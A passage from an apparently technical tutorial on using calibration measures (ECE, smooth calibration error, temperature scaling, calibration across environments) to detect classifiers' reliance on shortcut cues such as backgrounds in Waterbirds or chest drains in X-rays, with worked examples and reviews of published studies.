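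The smooth calibration error avoids this. It searches for the weighting of the errors that gives the largest total, but the weights may change only gradually with confidence:

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \max_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w(p_i)(y_i - p_i), \qquad |w(p)| \le 1, \quad |w(p)-w(p')| \le |p-p'|$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. In the randomised condition of example A, the confidence values differ by 0.281. The best weighting gives the underconfident images a weight of 1 and the overconfident ones 0.719, the lowest value the rule allows. The result is 0.5 × 0.208 − 0.5 × 0.719 × 0.073 = 0.078.

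That is much closer to the signed gap of 0.067 than to the ECE of 0.140. Errors in opposite directions still partly cancel if their confidence values are close together, so the smooth measure can understate a cue's effect. Its advantage is that a small change in confidence always produces a small change in the measure.

Kernel calibration error works in a similar way. It multiplies the errors of every pair of items and gives pairs with similar confidence more weight. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked it alongside ECE while training image classifiers. In most comparisons, the two measures correlated almost equally with the curvature of the loss, so the researchers concluded that their result didn't come from ECE's binning. A test for shortcut cues can also use kernel calibration error to check whether its result comes from binning.

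### Example A on every measure

These values assume unlimited data and a separate bin for each confidence value.

| Measure | Matched | Masked | Randomised | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | −0.067 | −0.135 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.281 |
| Classwise ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.155 |
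| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| Log loss | 0.252 | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.582 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking changes only the Brier score and the log loss. The intercept stays the same because the background shifts predictions towards "waterbird" on water exactly as much as it shifts them towards "landbird" on land.

### Small samples inflate ECE

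ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so random errors in accuracy can't cancel between bins. As Kumar and colleagues explain, a perfectly calibrated model will therefore show an ECE above zero on any finite test set. For a calibrated bin with confidence *c* and *n* items, the expected gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,c(1-c)}{\pi n}}$$

At a confidence of 0.9, this gives 0.076 for 10 items, 0.024 for 100 and 0.008 for 1,000. (The formula relies on a normal approximation, and the exact value for 10 items is 0.070.)

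Small samples inflate ECE, and conflicting items are usually rare, so their ECE is inflated most. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land but only 133 waterbirds on land. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated on both groups, with confidence around 0.9 and ten equally full bins, we would expect an ECE of about 0.035 for the landbirds and 0.066 for the waterbirds. This difference would come only from group size, but it would look as if the unusual background had nearly doubled the calibration error.

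Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) found this with real patients in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*. They trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on a dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Measures of ranking showed no significant difference between the groups, but several calibration measures looked worse for dark-skinned patients. The calibration difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned group to the size of the dark-skinned group.

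A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so that result alone doesn't prove the gap was spurious. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated data for which they knew the true probabilities. ECE, the maximum calibration error and ECE with the same number of samples in each bin all depended on sample size. The effect was clearest for well-calibrated models and faded as they made the models' calibration worse.

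That last finding matters when comparing conditions, because the bias can hide part of a real change. In example A, suppose a bin holds 20 of the images on which bird and background disagree. In the matched condition, the true gap is 0 but the expected measured gap is about 0.08. In the randomised condition, the true gap is 0.208, and the expected measured gap is also 0.208 because a gap that large almost never changes sign by chance. The measured rise is then about 0.125 instead of 0.208.

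### Correcting for sample size

The simplest remedy is to compare groups of equal size. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends either this or an unbiased estimator. Averaging over many random subsamples of the larger group uses more of its data than drawing a single subsample. The matched and masked conditions contain the same items, so they are already equal in size, but masking may still change how the predictions are distributed across the bins.

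Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, also help. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found less bias with them than with equal-width bins, where most of a confident network's predictions land in the top bin. The edges of equal-mass bins depend on the data, so each condition would get different bins unless the edges come from the pooled predictions of all conditions.

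The estimator that performed best in that paper is a poor choice for this test. It uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, but a shortcut cue can make accuracy fall as confidence rises. In the reversed condition of example A, accuracy is 0.973 at the lower confidence and 0.692 at the higher one, so the estimator would use a single bin and report a calibration error of 0.135 instead of 0.281.

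Debiased estimators subtract the error expected from chance. Kumar and colleagues analyse one for the squared calibration error:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(a_b - c_b)^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

If a bin has 10 items with confidence 0.9 and 8 of them are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.018, which leaves −0.008. Negative values are normal, and rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back. The number of items this estimator needs provably grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected one needs a number proportional to the number of bins. No such simple formula exists for ECE, but its bias can be estimated by adding simulated noise to each bin's accuracy and measuring how much the ECE rises. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster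 calculation.

A simulated baseline shows what a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same confidences:

1. Keep the confidence of every item in the condition.
2. Mark each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and otherwise as wrong.
3. Compute the ECE with the same bins as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, and compare the observed ECE with the average and the 95th percentile of the results.

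An observed ECE of 0.07 for the 133 waterbirds on land would be unremarkable next to an average of 0.066. Lane describes a version that also resamples the confidences, but reports that significance tests built on ECE in this way were unreliable, and became more so as the number of classes increased.

Ricci Lara and colleagues found another quantity that hardly depends on sample size. They fitted a slope and an intercept to the predictions, a method called Platt scaling, and measured how much this improved the Brier score and the log loss. On example A, though, this measure would miss most of the miscalibration, because a straight line can't correct errors in opposite directions. In the randomised condition, the fit lowers the log loss by only 0.004, from 0.417 to 0.413, although miscalibration accounts for 0.092 of the loss. The Brier score gets slightly worse.

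Even with these corrections, measuring calibration error requires enough data. According to Lane, the best binned estimators in one comparison needed at least 500 items to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect an error of 2%. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which is enough to detect the larger error but far too few for the smaller.

### Temperature scaling

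Many networks are overconfident before anyone touches a cue, and temperature scaling is a common way to correct this. It divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other and lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy can't change. Fitting takes four steps:

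1. Set aside labelled items that the network didn't train on and that the test won't use.
2. Save the network's logits for them.
3. Try a range of temperatures, and compute the log loss on these items for each.
4. Keep the temperature with the lowest loss, and divide the logits of every later item by it.

With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log odds by *T*, so the best temperature is the reciprocal of the calibration slope with the intercept fixed at 0. At a temperature of 1.5, log odds of 3.30 become 2.20 and a confidence of 0.964 becomes 0.90.

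Scaling with a single temperature makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) stress in *JUCAL* that this can leave a model overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones, even when the average looks right. Their method adjusts two constants but needs an ensemble of networks.

### Freezing or refitting the temperature

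When a test has several conditions, we can either fit the temperature once, on matched data, and use it for all of them, or fit a new temperature for each condition.

Freezing the temperature shows how a finished system behaves when the cue disappears or stops being informative. The system's users will have calibrated it on data like the training data, and nobody will recalibrate it when the backgrounds change. Freezing also prevents a network's general overconfidence from hiding part of the cue's effect. For the network that multiplied all of example A's log odds by 1.5, the temperature fitted on matched data is 1.5. At that temperature, the ECE rises from 0 in the matched condition to 0.140 in the randomised one, instead of rising by only 0.075.

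Refitting instead shows how good the confidences could be if someone had labelled data from the new condition, which is useful to know before deploying a classifier somewhere new. Kumar and colleagues note that a small labelled sample is enough, because recalibration has few parameters to fit. But refitting removes some of the error that a test for shortcut cues is meant to measure. All the models in this table are calibrated on matched data, so their frozen temperature is 1.

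| Model and condition | ECE, frozen | Refitted temperature | ECE, refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence stays at 0.90, accuracy falls to 0.80; masked | 0.100 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Example B, randomised | 0.333 | 3.79 | 0.217 |
| Example A, randomised | 0.140 | 1.19 | 0.144 |
| Example A, reversed | 0.281 | 1.52 | 0.311 |

After refitting, the model in the top row has a perfect ECE, and its fault is visible only in the temperature. In example B, where the background is the stronger evidence, refitting hides about a third of the error. In example A, it makes the ECE slightly worse. Refitting lowers the log loss there by reducing confidence where the features agree, which makes the classifier even more underconfident where they disagree.

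More flexible recalibration methods hide more of the cue's effect on calibration error. *V-ECE* (2026) describes calibration error as the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the loss of its best possible recalibration. Refitting with a method flexible enough to find that recalibration therefore gives a measured error of zero, regardless of the cue's effect. In example A's randomised condition, such a method would map both 0.973 and 0.692 to 0.90.

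If a study does refit, it should report the temperatures, since a jump from 1 to 3.79 is itself evidence of a large change.

It is better to fit a frozen temperature to a sample of the training images that the experimenter holds back before training starts than to the standard Waterbirds validation images. In the validation images, as in the test images, the background is randomised, so a temperature fitted to them already allows for an uninformative background. The images used in training are also unsuitable, because Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every one of them correctly, which would make almost any confidence look justified.

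### What to report

Calibration error doesn't measure sharpness, which is how informative the predictions are. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes SmoothECE, another binning-free measure, for this reason: its diagrams left out sharpness, which made two recalibration methods hard to compare. The minimum set of measures for a test with and without a cue therefore includes a score that covers both calibration and sharpness.

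| Report for each condition | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Number of items, in total and in each bin | Small groups have a higher ECE even when the model is calibrated |
| Accuracy and mean confidence | Their difference is the signed gap, which gives the direction of the error |
| ECE with the same bin edges throughout, and its simulated baseline | ECE includes errors that cancel in the signed gap, and the baseline shows how much of it chance would produce |
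| Brier score, split into calibration and refinement loss | The split separates miscalibration from the loss of information that removing a cue should cause |
| Reliability diagram | It shows at which confidence levels the model is overconfident or underconfident |
| The temperature fitted on matched data, with results before and after scaling | General overconfidence can offset the effect of the cue |

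A second ECE with a different number of bins is worth adding and takes almost no extra computation. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes binned estimates as notoriously unreliable because they change with the binning scheme. If the ranking of the conditions also changes with the number of bins, the data can't support a conclusion about the cue.

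## Comparing calibration where the cue holds and where it fails

To detect whether a classifier relies on a cue, we compare its calibration on several sets of data, and the result depends on how we divide the data. We could compare patients who have a chest drain with patients who don't, or compare a hospital where most patients with drains have a collapsed lung with a hospital where few do. A classifier that looks only at the drain can be perfectly calibrated both on patients with drains and on patients without them, yet badly miscalibrated at one of the hospitals.

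### Calibration across environments

Wald and colleagues call each source of data, such as a hospital, an environment. They require a classifier to be calibrated in every environment separately:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = r,\; E = e) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and every environment } e$$

Here $f(X)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class 1, and $E$ is the environment. If the condition holds, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of illness in every hospital, so the name of the hospital adds no information about illness once the score is known. At the two hospitals in the background section, 85% and 95% of patients with a score of 0.9 were ill, so the name does add information. Wald and colleagues define a spurious correlation by whether the environment adds information beyond the score.

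They illustrate it with lung cancer. Smoking causes the disease, infections visible on an X-ray result from it, and technicians leave marks on the X-rays. Hospitals may differ in how many of their patients smoke, but at every hospital smoking raises the risk of cancer by the same amount and cancer looks the same on an X-ray. Only the link between the marks and cancer varies from hospital to hospital.

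Scores can also be wrong in the same way everywhere. Suppose a classifier ignores the cue but is generally overconfident, with a confidence of 0.964 and an accuracy of 0.90 in every hospital. Its score corresponds to the same accuracy in each hospital, and Wald and colleagues prove that a single correction can then calibrate it in all of them without increasing its squared error in any. No such correction exists for the classifier in example A, where the bird is the stronger evidence. Its confidence of 0.973 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973 in the matched condition, 0.90 in the randomised condition and 0.692 in the reversed one. A test for reliance on a shortcut cue should therefore measure how the accuracy at a given score changes between environments, because a large calibration error that stays the same everywhere is not evidence of such reliance.

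### How many environments it takes

Being calibrated in two environments does not prove that a classifier ignores the cue. Wald and colleagues work out how many environments are enough for a linear classifier on normally distributed data. In their setup, the core features have the same distribution for each label in every environment, while the means and variances of the cue features change. If there are *d* cue features and the classifier is calibrated in more than 2*d* environments, its weights on the cue features must all be zero. The environments must be in "general position", which excludes sets whose environments differ in too regular a way but allows almost any set chosen at random.

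The case of one core feature *x* and one cue *q* shows where the number comes from. Suppose the classes are equally common and the two features are independent given the label. The core feature has mean +μ/2 for one class and −μ/2 for the other, with variance σ². In environment *i*, the cue has means ±μᵢ/2 and variance σᵢ². If the classifier's log odds are *s* = *wx* + *vq*, the true log odds for an item with score *s* are

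$$\frac{w\mu + v\mu_i}{w^2\sigma^2 + v^2\sigma_i^2}\; s$$

The classifier is calibrated when this fraction equals 1, which we can rearrange as

$$v\,(\mu_i - v\,\sigma_i^2) = w^2\sigma^2 - w\mu$$

The right-hand side is the same in every environment, so if the classifier uses the cue (*v* ≠ 0), μᵢ − *v*σᵢ² must be the same too. This means that all the environments must lie on one straight line when μᵢ is plotted against σᵢ². Two environments can easily meet this condition, but three will do so only by coincidence.

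For example, let the core feature have μ = 2 and σ² = 1. In one hospital the cue's mean difference and variance are both 1, and in another they are both 2. A classifier with *w* = 2 and *v* = 1 is perfectly calibrated in both, although it uses the cue. In a third hospital the cue is reversed, with a mean difference of −1 and a variance of 1, so the fraction is 3/5 and a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of only 0.79.

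The theorem is hard to apply to photographs. An image contains an unknown number of potential cues, possibly hundreds, so nobody can say how many environments would be enough. The proof also assumes a linear classifier and unlimited data. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as a motivation for the method more than a justification of it.

Their experiments give it some support. They trained 100 models with each of three methods on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label more strongly in one training environment than in the other. They measured each model's ECE on held-out data from both environments, then its accuracy on digits where the link between colour and label was reversed. The correlation between average ECE and accuracy was −0.92, while the correlation between simplified invariant risk minimisation's penalty and accuracy was −0.59. A model that always predicts the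 base rate would have a low ECE, so Wald and colleagues recommend choosing the lowest average ECE only among models that reach a set accuracy.

They also penalised miscalibration in each environment during training. On tissue images from a hospital the networks had never seen, this raised the average accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 66.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy varied a lot across the four runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points before and 4.9 after.

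### Calibration within cue groups

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed that ordinary training tends to produce classifiers that are calibrated within groups, and Kina and Petersen apply this result to groups defined by a cue. Suppose 75% of the training patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without a drain. To be calibrated in both groups, a classifier must use a different disease rate for each. A classifier that used only the drain would give every patient with a drain a probability of 0.75 and everyone else 0.25. On test data where half the patients in each group have a collapsed lung, its probabilities would be 0.25 too high for patients with a drain and 0.25 too low for the rest. A classifier that also used the appearance of the lungs would have smaller errors in the same directions.

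Kina and Petersen use "overconfident" to mean that the predicted probability of a collapsed lung is too high. If we instead measure confidence as the probability of the predicted class, the same error makes confidence too low for patients with a drain whom the classifier calls healthy, because a higher probability of disease means a lower probability of "healthy". Averaging confidence over all patients with drains can therefore hide the error, so a calibration test that compares cue groups should plot the predicted probability of one fixed class.

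### The prevalence formula

A formula from earlier work, which Kina and Petersen build on, converts a score from one disease rate (prevalence) to another. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill are the odds before anyone looks at the image, multiplied by a factor *L* for the evidence in the image. In a group with prevalence $\pi_g$, a calibrated score *r* satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = L \cdot \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

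If the prevalence changes to $\pi^*$ while ill and healthy patients in the group look the same as before, *L* stays the same. The new score $r^*$ then has the odds

$$\frac{r^*}{1-r^*} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Solving for $r^*$ gives the formula in the paper:

$$r^* = \frac{k_1 r}{k_1 r + k_0 (1-r)}, \qquad k_1 = \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}, \quad k_0 = \frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}$$

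In the group with drains, where 75% of patients are ill, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.5 when converted to a prevalence of 50%, because the term for illness is (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5 and the term for health is (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5. The image contained no evidence beyond the drain. In the group without drains, where 25% are ill, a score of 0.25 also becomes 0.5.

The formula subtracts log 3, or 1.10, from the log odds of every patient with a drain and adds 1.10 to the log odds of every patient without one. This cancels the device's contribution in the example about absence as a cue, where a patient whose lungs alone justified a probability of 0.90 received 0.964 with the device and 0.75 without it. The formula returns both probabilities to 0.90.

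The formula also helps when comparing hospitals. Wald and colleagues assume that the environment has no direct effect on the label, but real hospitals often violate this assumption because their patients differ. For the prostate cancer model in the background section, a calibrated score of 0.60 at the training cohort's disease rate of 46% becomes 0.42 at the British hospital's 29%, even if the model uses no shortcut cue. Converting the scores to a common rate before the comparison removes this difference if the disease looks the same in both places.

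### Why calibration within groups is compatible with reliance

Wald and colleagues treat calibration as a sign that a classifier doesn't use a spurious cue, while Kina and Petersen treat it as a result of using one. Both are right because they divide the data differently. The table compares the probability of "waterbird" predicted by the classifier in example A with the actual share of waterbirds in two environments.

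| Bird looks like | Background | Predicted probability | Actual share, background right 80% of the time | Actual share, background uninformative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird | Water | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.90 |
| Landbird | Water | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.10 |
| Waterbird | Land | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.90 |
| Landbird | Land | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.10 |

In the environment where the background matches the label 80% of the time, the classifier is calibrated on both water and land backgrounds, even though the background affects all its predictions. In the other environment, all four of its predicted probabilities are wrong.

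A classifier that ignores the background would give 0.90 to every bird that looks like a waterbird and 0.10 to every other bird. It would be calibrated overall in both environments. But where the background is informative, it would underestimate the share of waterbirds on water and overestimate it on land. So when calibration on matched data is measured separately for each background, the classifier that relies on the cue looks better than the one that doesn't.

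| Comparison | Classifier that uses the cue as the training data justify | Classifier that ignores the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue present and cue absent, matched data | Calibrated in both groups | Miscalibrated in opposite directions |
| Cue present and cue absent, randomised data | Miscalibrated in opposite directions | Calibrated in both groups |
| Environments with different cue strengths | Usually calibrated only where the cue is as strong as in training | Calibrated in all of them |

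Fairness research has a well-known version of this problem. When two groups have different disease rates, an imperfect classifier that is calibrated in both groups cannot also have equal average scores across the groups for both ill and healthy patients. Kina and Petersen avoid the conflict by requiring calibration to the same disease rate in both groups. They also turn the condition on average scores into a training penalty that grows with the difference in average score between patients with and without drains, measured separately for ill and healthy patients.

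### Recalibrating for chest drains

Kina and Petersen tested their idea on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. CheXpert has no labels for chest drains, so they used an earlier project's drain labels for some of the images to train a drain classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 balanced test images. They ran it on all the frontal X-rays and kept only those with very high or very low drain scores. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the other patients. The final dataset had 2,307 training images, 577 validation images and 100 test images, with the test images split equally among the four combinations of drain and disease.

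The drains in X-rays selected this way are probably easier to see than those in ordinary practice. The drain classifier may also have learned a shortcut. Drains and collapsed lungs often occur together, so the classifier may have partly relied on the collapsed lung to detect drains, and some of the images labelled "conflicting" may not actually conflict.

Kina and Petersen trained a DenseNet (a standard image network) in the ordinary way, then recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without drains. They fitted each correction on validation images, weighted so that ill and healthy patients counted equally. This raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on conflicting cases and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned cases.

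Recalibration normally preserves the order of the scores, but here it changed the AUROC because patients with and without a drain received different corrections. The conflicting cases are ill patients without a drain and healthy patients with one, so each comparison between an ill and a healthy patient is also a comparison between the two drain groups. Before recalibration, the AUROC was 0.23, meaning that the network gave the healthy patient the higher score in 77% of these pairs.

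Even a well-trained network can have an AUROC this low. Suppose an ideal classifier using the lungs alone would have an AUROC of 0.73, with normally distributed log odds, and that the presence of a drain adds 1.10 to the log odds while its absence subtracts 1.10. The AUROC would then be 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.12 on conflicting ones. The DenseNet's 0.995 and 0.23 are not far from what correct use of the training data would produce. The drop on aligned cases is also expected, because the recalibration removes a cue that is almost always helpful there.

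Kina and Petersen conclude that the network's features still contain diagnostic information and that the main problem is in its final classification step. The result supports the first claim, because recalibration cannot add information about the lungs, so the network must already have ranked patients within each drain group reasonably well. Its features may still be worse than those of a network trained without the cue, given the damage that Tsoy and Konstantinov found.

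The small test set also limits the conclusions. Each AUROC comes from about 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Kina and Petersen report the spread over ten training runs, but this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test images. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be chance, but differences of a few hundredths between competing methods could be.

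The test was repeated with two large pretrained networks, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, whose features were left unchanged. For MedSigLIP, recalibration raised the AUROC on conflicting cases from 0.58 to 0.85 and lowered it on aligned cases from 0.88 to 0.69. For MedImageInsight, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on conflicting cases and fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on aligned cases. If recalibration only removed the cue's influence, and both kinds of cases were equally difficult, the two AUROCs should end up about equal. The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain now lowered the predicted probability of a collapsed lung. Or a collapsed lung may be easier to see before a drain has removed the air.

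To apply the correction, a hospital has to know whether each new patient has a drain. A mistake moves the score in the wrong direction. For example, a patient without a drain whose lungs justify a score of 0.90 would have an uncorrected score of 0.75. If the drain detector wrongly identifies a drain, the formula lowers the score to 0.50 instead of raising it to 0.90.

### Confidence layer by layer

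Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for signs of a cue inside a network. They followed a method by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, who had trained networks on medical images with artificial cues added and attached linear probes to successive layers. Each probe predicts the disease from one layer, and its confidence is the distance between its probability and 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Boland and colleagues found that networks trained with an artificial cue were more overconfident than networks trained on clean images. Noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, and a small red square affected the later ones.

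Pedersen and colleagues applied this method to real cues. They attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's frozen image network and trained the probes to detect collapsed lungs in NIH-CXR14, another public X-ray collection. Confidence stayed low and stable through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for ill patients but stayed below 0.25 for healthy ones. Among the healthy patients, it was higher for those with a drain. The late rise resembles the effect of the red square, as Pedersen and colleagues expected for a small object such as a drain.

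This is weak evidence of reliance, since disease may also become easier to read in later layers. The distance from 0.5 also does not show the direction of a prediction. A healthy patient with a probability of 0.1 has the same confidence as one with a probability of 0.9. The curves would have to plot the disease probability itself to show that drains push predictions towards "collapsed lung".

The calibration results are even harder to interpret. The final probe was overconfident with and without drains, and only slightly better calibrated with them. Its AUROC also differed little, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. According to the dataset's labels, 13.9% of the test patients with drains had a collapsed lung, compared with 7.3% of those without. This difference in prevalence alone could explain the calibration result. A probe that ignored drains and gave both groups an average probability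 of 0.25 would overestimate the risk by 0.11 with drains and by 0.18 without them.

The overall disease rate rose from 3.1% in the training data to 10.4% in the test data. By the prevalence formula, a score of 0.50 that was correct at the training rate should correspond to a probability of 0.78 at the test rate, so the probe should have underestimated the probability of disease. Instead, its confidence for healthy patients implies that it gave them an average disease probability above 0.25. Something other than the change in prevalence must have made the probe overconfident, and comparing the two drain groups cannot identify it.

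Errors in the drain labels add to the uncertainty. People labelled the drains in images of collapsed lungs, but an automatic classifier labelled them in all the others. Pedersen and colleagues show five problem images from their manual check, and three of these contain a visible drain despite the label "no drain". They picked these images because they stood out, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. If they are common, many healthy patients with drains are in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

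Similar problems appeared in a second collection, PadChest, in a comparison of two makes of X-ray machine. For collapsed lungs, confidence jumped in an early layer, as it had with artificial noise. But images from one machine also have an "R" in the corner, so the cue could be either the machine's noise or the letter. Calibration was better for enlarged hearts, which had far more positive cases, and hardly differed between the machines.

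### Calibration error on conflicting images

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by creating the cue. In one experiment, Park and colleagues drew handwritten digits with textures and varied how often the texture matched the digit in training. They trained simple classifiers on fixed features from ten sources, then tested them on conflicting images, where the texture belonged to another digit.

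Testing on conflicting images alone is an extreme reversed condition in which the cue is never right, so even an ideal classifier has a large calibration error. The ECE is 0.37 for the classifier in example A and 0.75 for the one in example B, which follows the background. A classifier that ignores the cue and is calibrated on the core feature has an ECE of 0.

Park and colleagues did not list the ECE separately. They included it in a shortcut score:

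$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) + \text{texture choice} + \text{ECE}$$

Texture choice is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the texture's class, and all three terms refer to conflicting images. Subtracting the other two terms from the score gives the ECE in the last column:

| Texture matched in training | Accuracy | Texture choice | Score | Implied ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
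| 10% (chance) | 0.589 | 0.051 | 0.670 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.568 | 0.090 | 0.744 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.505 | 0.174 | 0.939 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.383 | 0.313 | 1.308 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.975 | 2.930 | 0.96 |

The ECE is already 0.21 when the texture matches only by chance and so carries no information. That part is ordinary miscalibration. The rest of the rise closely follows the loss of accuracy. Assuming the classifiers were overconfident at all confidence levels, their mean confidence was about 0.80 in the first row and 0.76 in the fourth, while their accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Through the fourth row, then, the ECE adds little information beyond accuracy. In the last row, the classifiers were nearly certain of their predictions, almost all of which were wrong.

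The score's terms overlap, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. When a classifier confidently assigns an image to the texture's class, that one mistake lowers accuracy, raises texture choice and usually increases the ECE, so the score counts it up to three times. They do not base their conclusions on the score, and report accuracy and texture choice as their main results.

The study also shows that a calibration test can quickly go out of date. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on photographs with textures that matched only by chance, and these networks classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly. After one more pass through training data in which the texture always matched, accuracy fell to 4.7%. A network that is fine-tuned after testing therefore needs to be tested again.

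### Matched and shifted data in text and images

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, compared calibration on matched and shifted data for both text and images. In one image dataset with nine classes, they stamped a different word, such as "Copyright" or "Private", on the training images of each class. A vision transformer with standard training classified 98% of matched images correctly, compared with 77% of images with random backgrounds and 74% of those with random watermarks. Its ECE was also higher on the shifted images, according to their charts.

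One approach trains two models to reduce reliance on several cues at once. The first is trained with cross-entropy plus a squared-error term to discourage overconfidence. The second learns from the first while random parts of its attention are masked, and its output is then recalibrated. On shifted data, the second model generally had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than an ordinarily trained model. It was also more accurate there, reaching 80% with random watermarks, so the lower ECE doesn't show that its confidence became more realistic.

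One of their text tasks shows the difference between calibration and reliance more clearly. The model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, and the shortcut cue is how many words they share. On a test set where nearly all the pairs share most of their words, the ordinary model was right on 85% of the duplicates but only 23% of the non-duplicates. The model trained only with the calibration loss was right on 82% and 21%. It relied on shared words about as much as the ordinary model did, even though Zhao and colleagues found this kind of model well calibrated on matched data. The full method was right on 70% and 55%. As with the chest drains, it improved accuracy where the cue fails but reduced it where the cue holds.

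### Calibration error on Waterbirds

An earlier paper, *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023), makes a direct comparison on Waterbirds. The researchers wanted classifiers to withhold a prediction when they were likely to be wrong. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then continued training while pushing its predictions towards equal probabilities on validation images it had misclassified. They measured ECE, as a percentage, on images with the training set's mix of backgrounds and on the standard test set, where the background is uninformative.

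| Method | ECE, matched | ECE, randomised | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.4 | 15.1 | 96.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 3.1 | 14.9 | 97.0 | 85.0 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.7 | 17.5 | 96.8 | 86.0 |
| Confidence minimisation | 1.8 | 13.9 | 96.8 | 86.5 |

Self-adaptive training, which mixes the model's own earlier predictions into the training labels, had the lowest ECE of the four methods on matched data but the highest on randomised data, where the background was no longer informative. A developer who chose a method by its matched ECE would therefore have picked the worst calibrated one for randomised data. The new method from Choi and colleagues had the lowest ECE on randomised data, but it was only 1.2 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

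For the ordinary network, ECE rose by 11.7 points and accuracy fell by 12.5, so the two changes may largely reflect the same mistakes. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE above the error rate, which was 15.7% on the randomised data. The network's ECE of 15.1% was close to that limit, which would happen if it were almost certain of nearly every answer.

Self-adaptive training exceeded the limit, with an ECE of 17.5% and an error rate of 14.0%, so at least 3.5 points of the ECE must come from underconfident predictions. Reliance on the background can produce this mixture, as in example A. But the method also adds a class for withheld predictions, which takes probability away from the two bird types and could lower confidence without any influence from the background. Separate reliability diagrams for water and land would help distinguish these explanations.

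### Building environments from one test set

Nobody needs to collect new photographs to compare environments on Waterbirds. The test set contains all four combinations of bird and background, so we can create different cue strengths by weighting the images:

1. Freeze the classifier and its temperature.
2. Choose how often the background should match the bird, for example 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.
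3. Within each type of bird, weight the aligned and conflicting images to give that share. The two kinds are equally common in the test set, so weights of 1.6 and 0.4 give 80%, and the reverse gives 20%.
4. Sort the predictions into the same confidence bins each time, and compute the weighted accuracy in each bin.
5. Compare the accuracy in each bin across the three versions. For an interval, use a bootstrap that redraws whole images and repeats the entire comparison.

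Weighting within each type of bird keeps the proportions of waterbirds and landbirds in all three versions the same as in the test set, so a change in the base rate cannot cause the difference. If a classifier ignores the background, each bin should have about the same accuracy in all three versions, even if it is generally overconfident. For the classifier in example A, accuracy would fall in the top bin and rise in the lower one as the background matched less often.

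Unequal weights make the estimates less precise. With weights of 1.6 and 0.4, the test set is about as informative as an equally weighted set 74% of its size. Reproducing the 95% match in the Waterbirds training data would require weights of 1.9 and 0.1, which would reduce this effective size to 55%.

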